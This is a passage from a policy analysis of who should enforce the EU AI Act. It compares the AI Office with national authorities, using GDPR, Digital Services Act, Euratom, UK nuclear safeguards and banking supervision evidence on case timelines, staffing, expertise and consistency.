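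Some lawyers agree at least in part. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty might not cover similar incidents in future. One of the Act's recitals also helps the Commission a little, because it exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

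The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale, or a version of one, than for an experimental model that never left the laboratory. The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events in July, because Article 101 did not yet apply. These disputes will slow the case down even if the Commission wins them, because it must write a decision that can withstand a court challenge.

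The Euratom case against the fuel factory at Lingen, which shipped uranium to the United States by mistake, moved much faster. The Commission heard about the shipment on 16 May 1990 and decided on 1 August, 77 days later, to impose administrators on the company. But the company admitted the facts, and nobody doubted that the treaty covered its plant, so the shorter time reflects the clarity of the rules as much as the speed of the enforcer.

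### Data protection and the lead authority

Under the GDPR, the national authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the investigation in each large cross-border case. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they are all represented, settles the dispute by a binding vote, and the lead authority then issues the final decision.

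This gives Ireland a large share of the work, because Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many other technology companies have their EU headquarters there. The table covers seven of the largest fines that the Irish Data Protection Commission had imposed by 2025. The time runs from the complaint, or from the start of the inquiry if there was no complaint.

| Company and subject | Start | Decision | Months | Fine |
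|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, users' data collected by outsiders | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | €265 million |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 | 24 | €405 million |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 | €345 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530 million |
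| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | 55 | €390 million |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | May 2018 | October 2024 | 77 | €310 million |

The median case took 33 months. In the slowest case, little of the delay came from the need for 27 countries to agree, which critics often blame. Ireland sent the other authorities its draft decision on LinkedIn in July 2024, more than six years after the complaint, and none of them objected. The final decision followed three months later.

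Disagreement mattered more in the case about Meta's data transfers to the United States. Ireland circulated its draft in July 2022, and the dispute over it took up most of the ten months before the final decision. Meta had earlier stopped the inquiry for about eight months by challenging it in the Irish High Court. The Commission would have faced a similar risk of litigation, though in the EU's courts.

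New rules should shorten the longest cases. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will apply from April 2027, gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months under a simpler procedure for straightforward cases. In complex cases, the authority can extend the 15-month limit by up to 12 months. With objections and a vote by the Board, a difficult case could still take over two and a half years, which is close to the present median but far less than the 77 months that LinkedIn's case took.

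### The Commission's case against X

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sent its first request for information to X, formerly Twitter, on 12 October 2023 and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, just under two years after opening proceedings and almost 26 months after the first request.

Four of the seven Irish cases took longer than that, two took about as long and one was quicker. The decision against X settled only the questions about its misleading blue ticks, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The harder questions, about illegal content and disinformation, were still open.

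The Commission published its preliminary findings on these three points in July 2024, less than seven months after opening the case. It then took nearly 17 months to turn them into a decision. X had a right to see the file and reply, but that alone is unlikely to account for such a long gap. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for closing a case, so the Commission did not have to explain the delay.

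Its record in other fields varies even more widely:

- It took 79 months, from November 2010 to June 2017, to fine Google under competition law for favouring its own shopping service.
- It took 13 months to fine Apple in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology companies that sets a target of 12 months.
- It took 105 days in 2024 to make TikTok's promise to withdraw a rewards scheme binding. TikTok had suspended the scheme two days after the case opened.

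The Commission's cases therefore took from about three months to more than six years, a wider range than in the Irish table. A target date seems to have sped up Apple's case, and the company's cooperation sped up TikTok's. In this small sample, those two factors look at least as important as whether the enforcer is central or national.

### What slows the Commission down?

Some of the delay comes from procedures that protect companies, such as the right to reply to preliminary findings before a fine. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reports one expert's view that the order of the AI Office's first steps, and its use of structured dialogue, will affect how seriously providers take the Office. Dialogue can produce documents sooner than a formal case, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can also use it to delay a formal case.

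Politics can also delay the Commission. It takes major decisions collectively, so the trade commissioner can object to a fine on an American company. In September 2025, the trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google for several days because of negotiations over US tariffs. Weeks after the decision on X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Data protection authorities must by law be independent of their governments, so a trade minister has no formal way to delay their decisions.

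It is unclear how far such pressure has affected the AI cases. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Twelve weeks later the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. Caution about trade, the unsettled law or a shortage of staff could explain that. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

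If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would decide around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be obsolete. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators consider measures such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. Such a measure would be useful only if regulators imposed it early.

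### Emergency orders

Italy's action against ChatGPT shows how quickly a national authority can intervene. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

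The authority set out its conditions on 11 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer information for users and a way to object to the use of their data. The final decision, a €15 million fine, came in November 2024, about 19 months after the emergency order, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Italy issued a similar emergency order even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, two days after asking the company for information.

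Italy's data protection authority could act alone against ChatGPT because OpenAI did not yet have its main EU establishment in another member state. OpenAI has since made Ireland its European base, so the Irish authority now leads GDPR cases against it. Other authorities can still issue urgent orders under the GDPR, but only for their own territory and for up to three months.

Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used the regulation's urgency procedure to ban Meta's personalised advertising in July 2023. At Norway's request, the European Data Protection Board decided in October to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area, and instructed Ireland to impose it within two weeks. That decision came a little over three months after Norway's order, while the ordinary case about the same advertising had taken 55 months to reach its first decision.

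The AI Act makes it harder for a national authority to issue an order of this kind against a chatbot whose developer also made the model, because only the AI Office supervises such chatbots. A national authority that suspects a breach has to refer it to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will take up the case. By comparison, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023. The AI Office may answer much sooner, but the national authority has no way to speed up the answer.

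National authorities keep their emergency powers under data protection law. Those powers would help if a chatbot leaked medical records, but probably not if it gave users instructions for attacking a power station, because the instructions might not involve personal data. Under the AI Act's own procedure for dangerous systems, a national authority can ban an AI system it supervises within weeks of finishing its evaluation, though the first ban covers only that authority's country.

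## Where is the expertise?

The Commission's own laboratories can analyse nuclear material for Euratom's inspectors, using methods that scientists have refined over decades. The AI Office has about 70 people in the two units that enforce the AI Act, and it depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. National authorities often know more about hospitals, banks or policing than either group, but most would probably struggle to evaluate a frontier model.

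### Laboratories inside the plants

The Commission's safeguards staff, well over a hundred people based in Luxembourg, include physicists, chemists, engineers and specialists in nuclear accounting. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, helps to train the inspectors. They practise at its site in Ispra, Italy, on uranium and plutonium samples whose contents the instructors know, so trainees soon learn if they have misread an instrument.

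JRC scientists in Karlsruhe, Germany, analyse samples that inspectors take at nuclear plants. Their colleagues in Geel, Belgium, make reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments.

Reprocessing plants are a harder problem because they dissolve spent fuel in acid and handle plutonium as a liquid. Sending all their samples to Karlsruhe would mean frequent shipments of highly radioactive material and long waits for results. The Commission therefore opened laboratories inside the plants at Sellafield in 1999 and at La Hague, in northern France, in 2000. JRC analysts worked in both.

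One of their methods passes X-rays through a small vial of solution. Each element absorbs sharply more X-rays above a certain energy, and the size of the jump at plutonium's energy shows how much plutonium the solution contains. In another, the analyst adds a known amount of a rare isotope as a tracer. If the analyst adds 2 mg of tracer and finds five atoms of the sample's own plutonium for every tracer atom, the sample contained about 10 mg of plutonium.

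These results do not depend on the operator's instruments. If a plant's equipment understated incoming plutonium by 1%, someone could remove that 1% without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. An inspector using the same equipment would repeat the error.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The office took about two years to reach that size. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer in which Commissioner Virkkunen put the total at over 140. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

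Much of the office does other work, such as promoting innovation and robotics. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance and safety units together had 71 people in summer 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The gap between 36 and 40 may reflect vacancies or different ways of counting.

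More than 30 companies received the office's first requests for information, so the safety unit has little more than one person for each. Only some of those companies make models with systemic risk, which reduces the unit's workload, but a single evaluation can involve a biologist, a security specialist and several engineers for weeks.

The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units in 2027, which would bring them to about 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. The office has done too few evaluations for anyone to know which figure is closer to the number it needs.

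The new posts are for contract staff, who can usually stay in Commission departments for no more than six years. An evaluator who joined in 2027 would probably have to leave by 2033, when their experience would be most valuable. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council asked the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Recitals are not binding, and this one leaves funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

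### Why is hiring hard?

In autumn 2025 the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. As Transformer points out, technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The office can still attract people who care about public service or want to work on safety, and it has hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

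Money is not the only obstacle to hiring. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, has since taken it.

The British institute shows that a public body can grow faster under different rules. By August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil-service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

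The institute is not a regulator, so it needs fewer lawyers and can spend more of its money on research. Even so, the comparison suggests that the AI Office's hiring rules have kept it from recruiting some people. Changing the rules would be difficult, because the same staff regulations cover all the EU institutions.

### Help from outside

The Commission can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of whether models could assist with weapons or cyberattacks. Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff, but they may take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

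The scientific panel is another source of expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026 for two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). They advise on matters such as how to classify and evaluate models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

National authorities can also consult the panel. They may have to pay fees, which after the Omnibus match what the Commission pays for similar work. An Estonian authority that could not justify hiring a specialist in language models could therefore pay one for a few days' work.

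The panel's capacity is limited because its members have other jobs. If each gave 20 days a year, they would provide 1,200 days, the equivalent of five or six full-time employees. That is enough to review an evaluation or spot a bad method, but not to supervise 30 companies.

### Who decides when a test is finished?

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to models will not be enough, because developers still partly define what compliance and safety mean. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions.

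The choice of when to stop can determine the result. Suppose a developer asks a model 200 times to break into a protected server, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

After a short test, the developer could truthfully report that the model never succeeded, even though an attacker who ran it thousands of times would expect dozens of successes. A test of 1,000 attempts would have only about a 0.004% chance of missing the ability altogether. An official with experience of such tests would ask for the longer one, but a less experienced official might accept the first result.

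In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They said the EU should build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on computing use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. These teams would resemble the JRC analysts at La Hague, who work inside the plant but measure independently of its operator.

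### What do national authorities have?

The Irish Data Protection Commission, one of Ireland's 15 AI authorities, grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to about 250 in 2024, when its budget was about €28 million. A national authority can therefore become large if its government keeps funding it, but this growth took a decade, and most of the staff work on data protection.

Bodies that concentrate on AI are smaller. Spain planned for its AI agency to have about 80 staff by 2026. The Dutch data protection authority was due to receive about €3.6 million in 2026 for coordinating the supervision of algorithms, up from €1 million in 2023. If each employee cost €120,000, the 2026 budget would pay for about 30 people. The AI Act does not require either body to have a team for frontier models, and neither could easily spare one.

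### The advantages of one team

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small, and that many of them prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. If 27 authorities each wanted ten evaluators, they would be competing to hire 270 people, mostly to examine the same models, which one office could do with far fewer.

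A central team also learns faster. Suppose 20 new models needed a full evaluation each year. If the member states shared the work equally, each would get a case about every 16 months, and its staff might use a different set of tools each time. A single team would evaluate nearly two a month. It could notice that two developers had made the same mistake, or that one had passed a test only by making the test easier.

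Several of the largest American developers have their European base in Dublin, so under a system like the GDPR's, Ireland would supervise most of them. The Irish authority would build expertise through repeated cases, as the AI Office can, but the other 26 states would depend on an authority whose budget they did not control. For frontier models, the realistic alternative to the AI Office is therefore supervision by one or two national authorities rather than by all 27 equally.

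### What a central team would miss

Judging many high-risk systems takes more than knowledge of AI. A hospital tool that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might detect 90% of cases and correctly clear 90% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

An AI specialist can calculate that 84% of the tool's alarms are false, but whether that makes it dangerous depends on how the ward works. The tool may save lives if staff can check each alarm with a quick blood test, but nurses who already hear hundreds of alarms a day may start to ignore its alarms. A medical device inspector is more likely to know which questions to ask, just as a former detective would be with a tool for analysing evidence.

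Novelli and colleagues suggest that an existing national regulator host a "competence centre" to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Lawyers, computer scientists and other specialists at the centre would form teams for particular cases. In Germany, the host could be the financial supervisor BaFin or the Federal Network Agency. The researchers consider this more robust than a new agency, but they expect technical posts to be hard to fill.

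Concentrating expertise in one office also creates a risk of losing it quickly. If a developer hired five of the AI Office's best evaluators, the EU would have no second team to take over. National authorities could lose staff too, as many pay less than the Commission, but losing one team would still leave others. The AI Office can reduce the risk by writing down its methods and testing alongside national bodies. It also needs rules on how soon its staff can join a company they have supervised.

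### What happened when Britain left Euratom?

When Britain left the EU and Euratom in January 2020, it had to replace a regional inspectorate with a national one. Euratom safeguards continued in Britain until 31 December. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated the safety and security of British nuclear sites, then took over safeguards.

According to ONR's *Annual report and accounts published* (2021), the project involved a new function, team, processes and IT system. The IT system had to process operators' accounts and produce Britain's reports to the IAEA. The government also needed new agreements with the IAEA and new regulations. Those regulations kept most of Euratom's requirements, but each operator now had to write a plan for controlling its nuclear material, get ONR to approve it, and follow it.

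Most of the figures below come from *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) and *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), two assessments by BEIS, then the UK's energy ministry. The first set-up estimate comes from Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, and the staff numbers are from ONR (2022).

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
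| Preparation | 2017 to the end of 2020 |
| Safeguards staff | 6 before, 26 after |
| Staff needed, by the 2018 estimate | 30 to 35 |
| Set-up cost, first estimate | £10 million |
| Set-up cost, 2018 estimate | About £28 million |
| Yearly running cost, 2018 estimate | £8.6 million to £10.5 million |
| Britain's earlier yearly share of Euratom's safeguards budget | £3.3 million to £4.9 million |

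ONR added 20 people, not all of them inspectors, because the team also needed nuclear accountants and reporting specialists. In 2020 BEIS estimated the work at 7,242 person-days a year, or about 33 people working 220 days each. ONR reported 26 people. Staff from other parts of ONR may have made up the difference, or the estimate may have been too high.

Britain's national safeguards system was expected to cost roughly two to three times as much to run as Britain's share of the Euratom budget. Some of that increase comes from losing shared systems and staff. But Britain's share was not based on the cost of inspecting British plants. Sellafield alone accounts for almost half of ONR's expected safeguards costs, so the other members may have been subsidising its inspections. The comparison therefore probably overstates the savings from pooling.

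ONR also had little time. Mina Golshan, who led the project, warned members of Parliament in 2017 that ONR would not match Euratom's standards by March 2019, the original leaving date. In later evidence to the UK Parliament, she distinguished Britain's international obligations from Euratom's arrangements, which had their own scope and coverage. The transition period gave ONR 21 more months.

ONR reported that Britain met all its international safeguards obligations in the first year. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* records two inspections rated "amber", meaning operators had to close gaps in compliance. ONR also inspected some sites jointly with its safety and security inspectors, which spares operators separate visits and lets the teams share what they find. Euratom's inspectors cannot do this as easily because national regulators handle safety.

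An independent audit of the whole project would be stronger evidence than ONR's own reports. The closest equivalent seems to be a statutory review that the government published in 2023. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations*, the review found that some parts of the regulations worked well and others needed amendment. The resulting changes include clearer requirements for operators and the removal of leftover rules about the move from Euratom. None of these changes suggests a serious failure, but the review examined the regulations rather than the project's cost or management.

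### Would AI supervision be as easy to replace?

Britain's experience suggests that a country that already has a strong regulator can replace a regional inspectorate in three or four years, but that early cost estimates may be far too low. A member state that wanted to supervise AI models itself would face similar costs for secure computers, testing software and staff training, and these would not be much lower in a small country. The Netherlands might manage them, but Malta would pay far more for each company it supervised.

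An annual fee for large AI developers could help, because a supervisor's budget would then grow with the industry. ONR has charged operators for safeguards since 2022, and even before that they paid for almost all of its safety and security work. BEIS noted that a firm might avoid declaring itself to the regulator if doing so led to a bill. Among AI developers, that risk is small for a company as visible as OpenAI, but larger for a little-known one whose model has just crossed a threshold.

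In other respects, ONR had an easier task than an AI authority would. Its staff could learn accounting methods that had been stable for decades, while AI evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy for new models. The plants were all in Britain, while most leading AI developers are based outside the EU. ONR also did not have to compete for inspectors with companies offering a million dollars a year.

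## Which arrangement treats like cases alike?

Two authorities with the same rules and equally skilled staff can still treat the same firm differently. The best evidence comes from banking, where central supervisors have generally been stricter than local ones. In Germany, the European Central Bank (ECB) also treated banks more equally than the national supervisors had. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy. Nobody can yet make the same comparison under the AI Act, because its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

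### Why authorities differ

Authorities may read the same rule differently. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of hiring tools. One authority might be satisfied if a recruiter can overrule the tool, while another might require the recruiter to read some of the rejected CVs.

National authorities may also have unequal resources. An authority with no data scientists can only read the provider's documents, and may miss an undocumented fault that an authority with three might find by testing the tool itself.

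Finally, an authority may go easy on a firm that brings its country jobs and taxes. If the tool's maker employs 2,000 people in a town with high unemployment, a ban would hurt that town most, while many of the applicants the tool unfairly rejects may live abroad.

### Choosing a mild supervisor

Firms can exploit these differences if the law assigns each firm to the authority of its home country, as the GDPR largely does in cross-border cases. In the invented example below, a firm must decide whether to obey a rule.

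| | Strict country | Mild country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of obeying the rule | €3 million | €3 million |
| Chance of a fine each year for breaking it | 50% | 10% |
| Size of the fine | €10 million | €5 million |
| Average yearly cost of breaking the rule | €5 million | €0.5 million |

The firm saves money by obeying the rule in the strict country, but in the mild country it saves €2.5 million a year by breaking it. If moving its headquarters to the mild country cost €4 million, the firm would recover that in less than two years. The strict country would lose the headquarters jobs, which would give it a reason to become milder too.

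American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing their type of licence. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender. One of its federal regulators was looking more closely at its property valuations, and another disliked some of its riskier mortgages. In 2007 Countrywide became a savings bank, which moved it to a third regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation largely blamed the collapse on regulators that acted late and did not work consistently with each other.

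Providers of AI systems have less to gain from moving, because any national authority can act against a system that is on sale in its country. Suppose a firm sells a faulty tool in ten countries, and each authority independently has a 10% chance of examining it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If only the home authority could act, the chance would be 10%. The real advantage is probably smaller, because each authority may wait for another to do the work.

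Firms still have some choice over who checks and supervises them. When a high-risk system needs an outside check, the provider may normally pick any suitable notified body in the EU, and could look for a lenient one. Split enforcement also lets a firm influence whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises its chatbot, because a chatbot built on the firm's own model comes under the AI Office. Few firms would choose a model for that reason alone, but it could decide between two otherwise similar options.

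### Two examiners for the same bank

Simply comparing supervisors' ratings can mislead, because a supervisor that gives worse ratings may be stricter or may have weaker banks. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to separate these two explanations.

American banks with a state licence have both a state and a federal supervisor. A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, led most of these supervisors to take turns examining banks, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. The timetable was fixed in advance, so federal examiners could not choose to visit when a bank was in trouble. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that both supervisors gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

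The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and cover capital, quality of assets, management, earnings, access to cash, and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners were stricter on all six. The gap was widest for management, where examiners rely most on their own judgement. The average gap equalled about a third of the normal variation in a bank's rating over time.

| Change in a bank's overall rating | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
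|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Most examinations left the rating unchanged. At a bank's first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by an average of about seven per hundred banks. At the state examination that followed, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about five per hundred, so state examiners reversed much of the net downgrade.

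Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits under federal supervisors than under state ones. Some of these changes began in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination.

The banks' later record suggests that the federal examiners' strictness was justified. Banks that federal examiners had rated much worse than state examiners were more likely to end up in serious trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the likelihood by about 40%. Federal examinations had no measurable effect on the growth of lending, at least in the short run.

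This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random. Agarwal and colleagues stated in their 2013 draft that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the paper published in 2014 they wrote only that it may do so.

The study also included only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination in the rotation, so its results describe how supervisors treat firms that seem healthy. It provides much less evidence on how they treat firms already in difficulty, a gap that matters for regulators of dangerous technology.

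### Why were state examiners milder?

Concern for the local economy was the strongest explanation for the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, so state supervisors became more lenient relative to federal ones when banks were most likely to need attention.

Limited resources mattered too. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, so hiring more people might not help unless they were well trained.

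The researchers found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency, since measures of corruption in a state did not predict how lenient its examiners were. The prospect of a job in finance did not seem to make examiners lenient either, since those in the more lenient states moved into the industry less often. Large banks pay higher fees to state supervisors, employ more people and are harder to understand, and any of these could explain why state examiners were especially lenient towards them.

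Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined each bank every year. Researchers compared these banks with similar ones that had only federal supervisors and found that ratings became milder after the two began to alternate. Sharing the work saved money but reduced the influence of the stricter supervisor. A regional body that took turns with national authorities might have the same problem.

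### Who runs a mixed team?

The euro area divides the work differently. On 4 November 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of almost 130 banks. The main tests are whether a bank's assets exceed €30 billion or equal at least 20% of its home country's annual output. Banks under direct ECB supervision hold almost 82% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026).

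Several thousand smaller banks stayed with national supervisors, although the National Audit Office of Finland points out that the ECB has overall responsibility for how well this supervision works. The ECB can also take over supervising a small bank that is close to failure.

A joint supervisory team supervises each large bank from day to day. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, describe three layers:

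- a coordinator from the ECB, who must not come from the bank's home country;
- a deputy from the home supervisor, and one from each other participating country where the bank has a substantial business;
- supervisors from the ECB and from the same national authorities.

A German bank with a large French subsidiary therefore has French supervisors on its team. A German bank whose only foreign business is in New York does not, so Germans make up a larger share of its team.

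National authorities choose which of their staff join a team, but under the rules reproduced by Better Regulation, the ECB may require them to change an appointment. The main decisions go to a Supervisory Board made up of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and representatives of the national supervisors. The Board proposes decisions to the ECB's Governing Council, so Germany takes part in a decision about a German bank but cannot block it alone.

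The early teams drew more of their staff from national authorities than this design suggests. The ECB had underestimated its workload and asked for 117 more posts only four months after it started. On the teams for some smaller banks under its supervision, only the coordinator came from outside the home authority.

In *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), the European Court of Auditors concluded that the ECB had too little control over the skills and composition of its teams. Conflicting reporting lines made the work less efficient, and the ECB's appraisals of national staff were not binding. Inspections at the banks usually included very few ECB staff, and a supervisor from the bank's home or host country led most inspections. The auditors recommended that someone from another country lead more of them. They could only partly assess the ECB's efficiency because it refused to give them some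 documents.

### What changed when the ECB took over?

Haselmann and colleagues compared different banks' loans to the same firm to test whether supervisors treated like cases alike. They used German records from 2008 to 2017 for 43 banks, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed under the German authorities.

Every bank in the study used its own model to calculate a risk weight for each loan. The risk weight is the share of the loan that counts toward the capital the bank must hold. Supervisors approve these models and can demand changes. A low risk weight saves the bank money, so the bank benefits from a lenient supervisor.

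Before the ECB began supervising the larger banks, those banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for loans to the same firm, yet the larger banks' loss rates were 0.6 percentage points higher. The difference in risk weights disappeared after the ECB took over supervision.

In the strictest version of the test, moving to ECB supervision raised banks' risk weights by 7.1 percentage points compared with banks that stayed under national supervision. If a bank must hold capital worth 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs €5.25 million of capital for a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50%. At 57.1%, it needs about €6 million.

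The team's make-up also mattered. Excluding banks whose teams consisted mostly of national staff increased the effect to 8.4 points. Among mid-sized banks of similar complexity, those with a smaller share of home supervisors on their teams also reported higher risk weights. A foreign coordinator may therefore not be enough to make a team independent if most of its members come from the home authority.

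The changes that such studies found in large banks after 2014 might have had other causes, such as the end of the financial crisis. To check this, the researchers drew an artificial line at €15 billion among smaller banks that had all stayed with national supervisors. Banks above the line showed no similar change.

Studies of other countries have found similar results. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, used loan records from 15 countries between 2012 and 2017, including Romania and the Czech Republic, where supervision had not changed. ECB supervision reduced lending to firms with poor credit records. For a one-standard-deviation fall in a firm's credit quality, lending fell by about 8% in countries that the debt crisis had hit hard, such as Italy and Spain, and by about 5% elsewhere. Lending to firms without overdue loans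 rose.

*Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?*, a study of 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018, also found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national supervisors. Baum and colleagues, who followed euro-area banks from 2010 to 2021, found that lending by ECB-supervised banks grew more slowly but more steadily. The steadying effect was clearest in countries where supervision had been weak.

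Researchers disagree about why national supervisors were milder. Haselmann and colleagues found that German supervisors had favoured large banks but not troubled ones. They took this as a sign that large banks influenced their supervisors, rather than that supervisors were protecting the local economy. Altavilla and colleagues found no special effect for the largest bank in each country, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In their data, the effect was strongest for very large banks and in countries with weak public institutions. The American evidence, by contrast, pointed to local unemployment. A reform that addresses only one of these causes could easily miss the one that matters in a given country.

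### The price of equal treatment

The ECB seems to have known less about the banks than the national supervisors did. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well each bank's model ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After 2014, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for banks that stayed under national supervision. It fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the larger banks that moved to the ECB, though their models still ranked borrowers better.

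The change also shifted risk from banks supervised by the ECB to banks supervised nationally. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same firm by about 10% compared with banks under national supervision, and they cut most for risky borrowers. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found a similar fall in lending around the launch of ECB supervision, as large banks tried to strengthen their finances. Smaller banks, still under national supervisors, took on more of the risky loans and bonds.

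Baum and colleagues also found that lending by nationally supervised banks grew faster where the ECB supervised a larger share of the market, but they interpret this as a benefit of a safer banking system. Both readings may be partly right. Split enforcement of AI rules could have a similar effect if the AI Office became much stricter than national authorities, since customers might turn to suppliers that national authorities supervise.

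The ECB's central supervision has not been fully consistent either. In 2023, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the ECB applied its rules unevenly and was too lenient with the banks with the highest risks, according to Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The Cyprus Mail (2023) also reported that nine of 22 national supervisors had supplied too few people for the mixed teams. The ECB (2023) replied that its approach was the most efficient and effective, and pointed to the fall in bad loans.

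There is also evidence for keeping supervisors close to the firms they check. Baum and colleagues cite one study in which Chinese regulators took more enforcement action after supervision moved from the national to the city level, and another in which American banks became more likely to fail after supervisors closed nearby field offices. Local supervisors are therefore not always lenient. How strict they are may depend largely on whether they answer to local politicians or to a distant headquarters.

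### How far does banking resemble AI?

Bank supervisors repeatedly examine the same firms and rate them on a common scale, and researchers can later check those ratings against losses and failures. AI authorities have no common scale, and a hiring tool that discriminates may never produce a visible failure.

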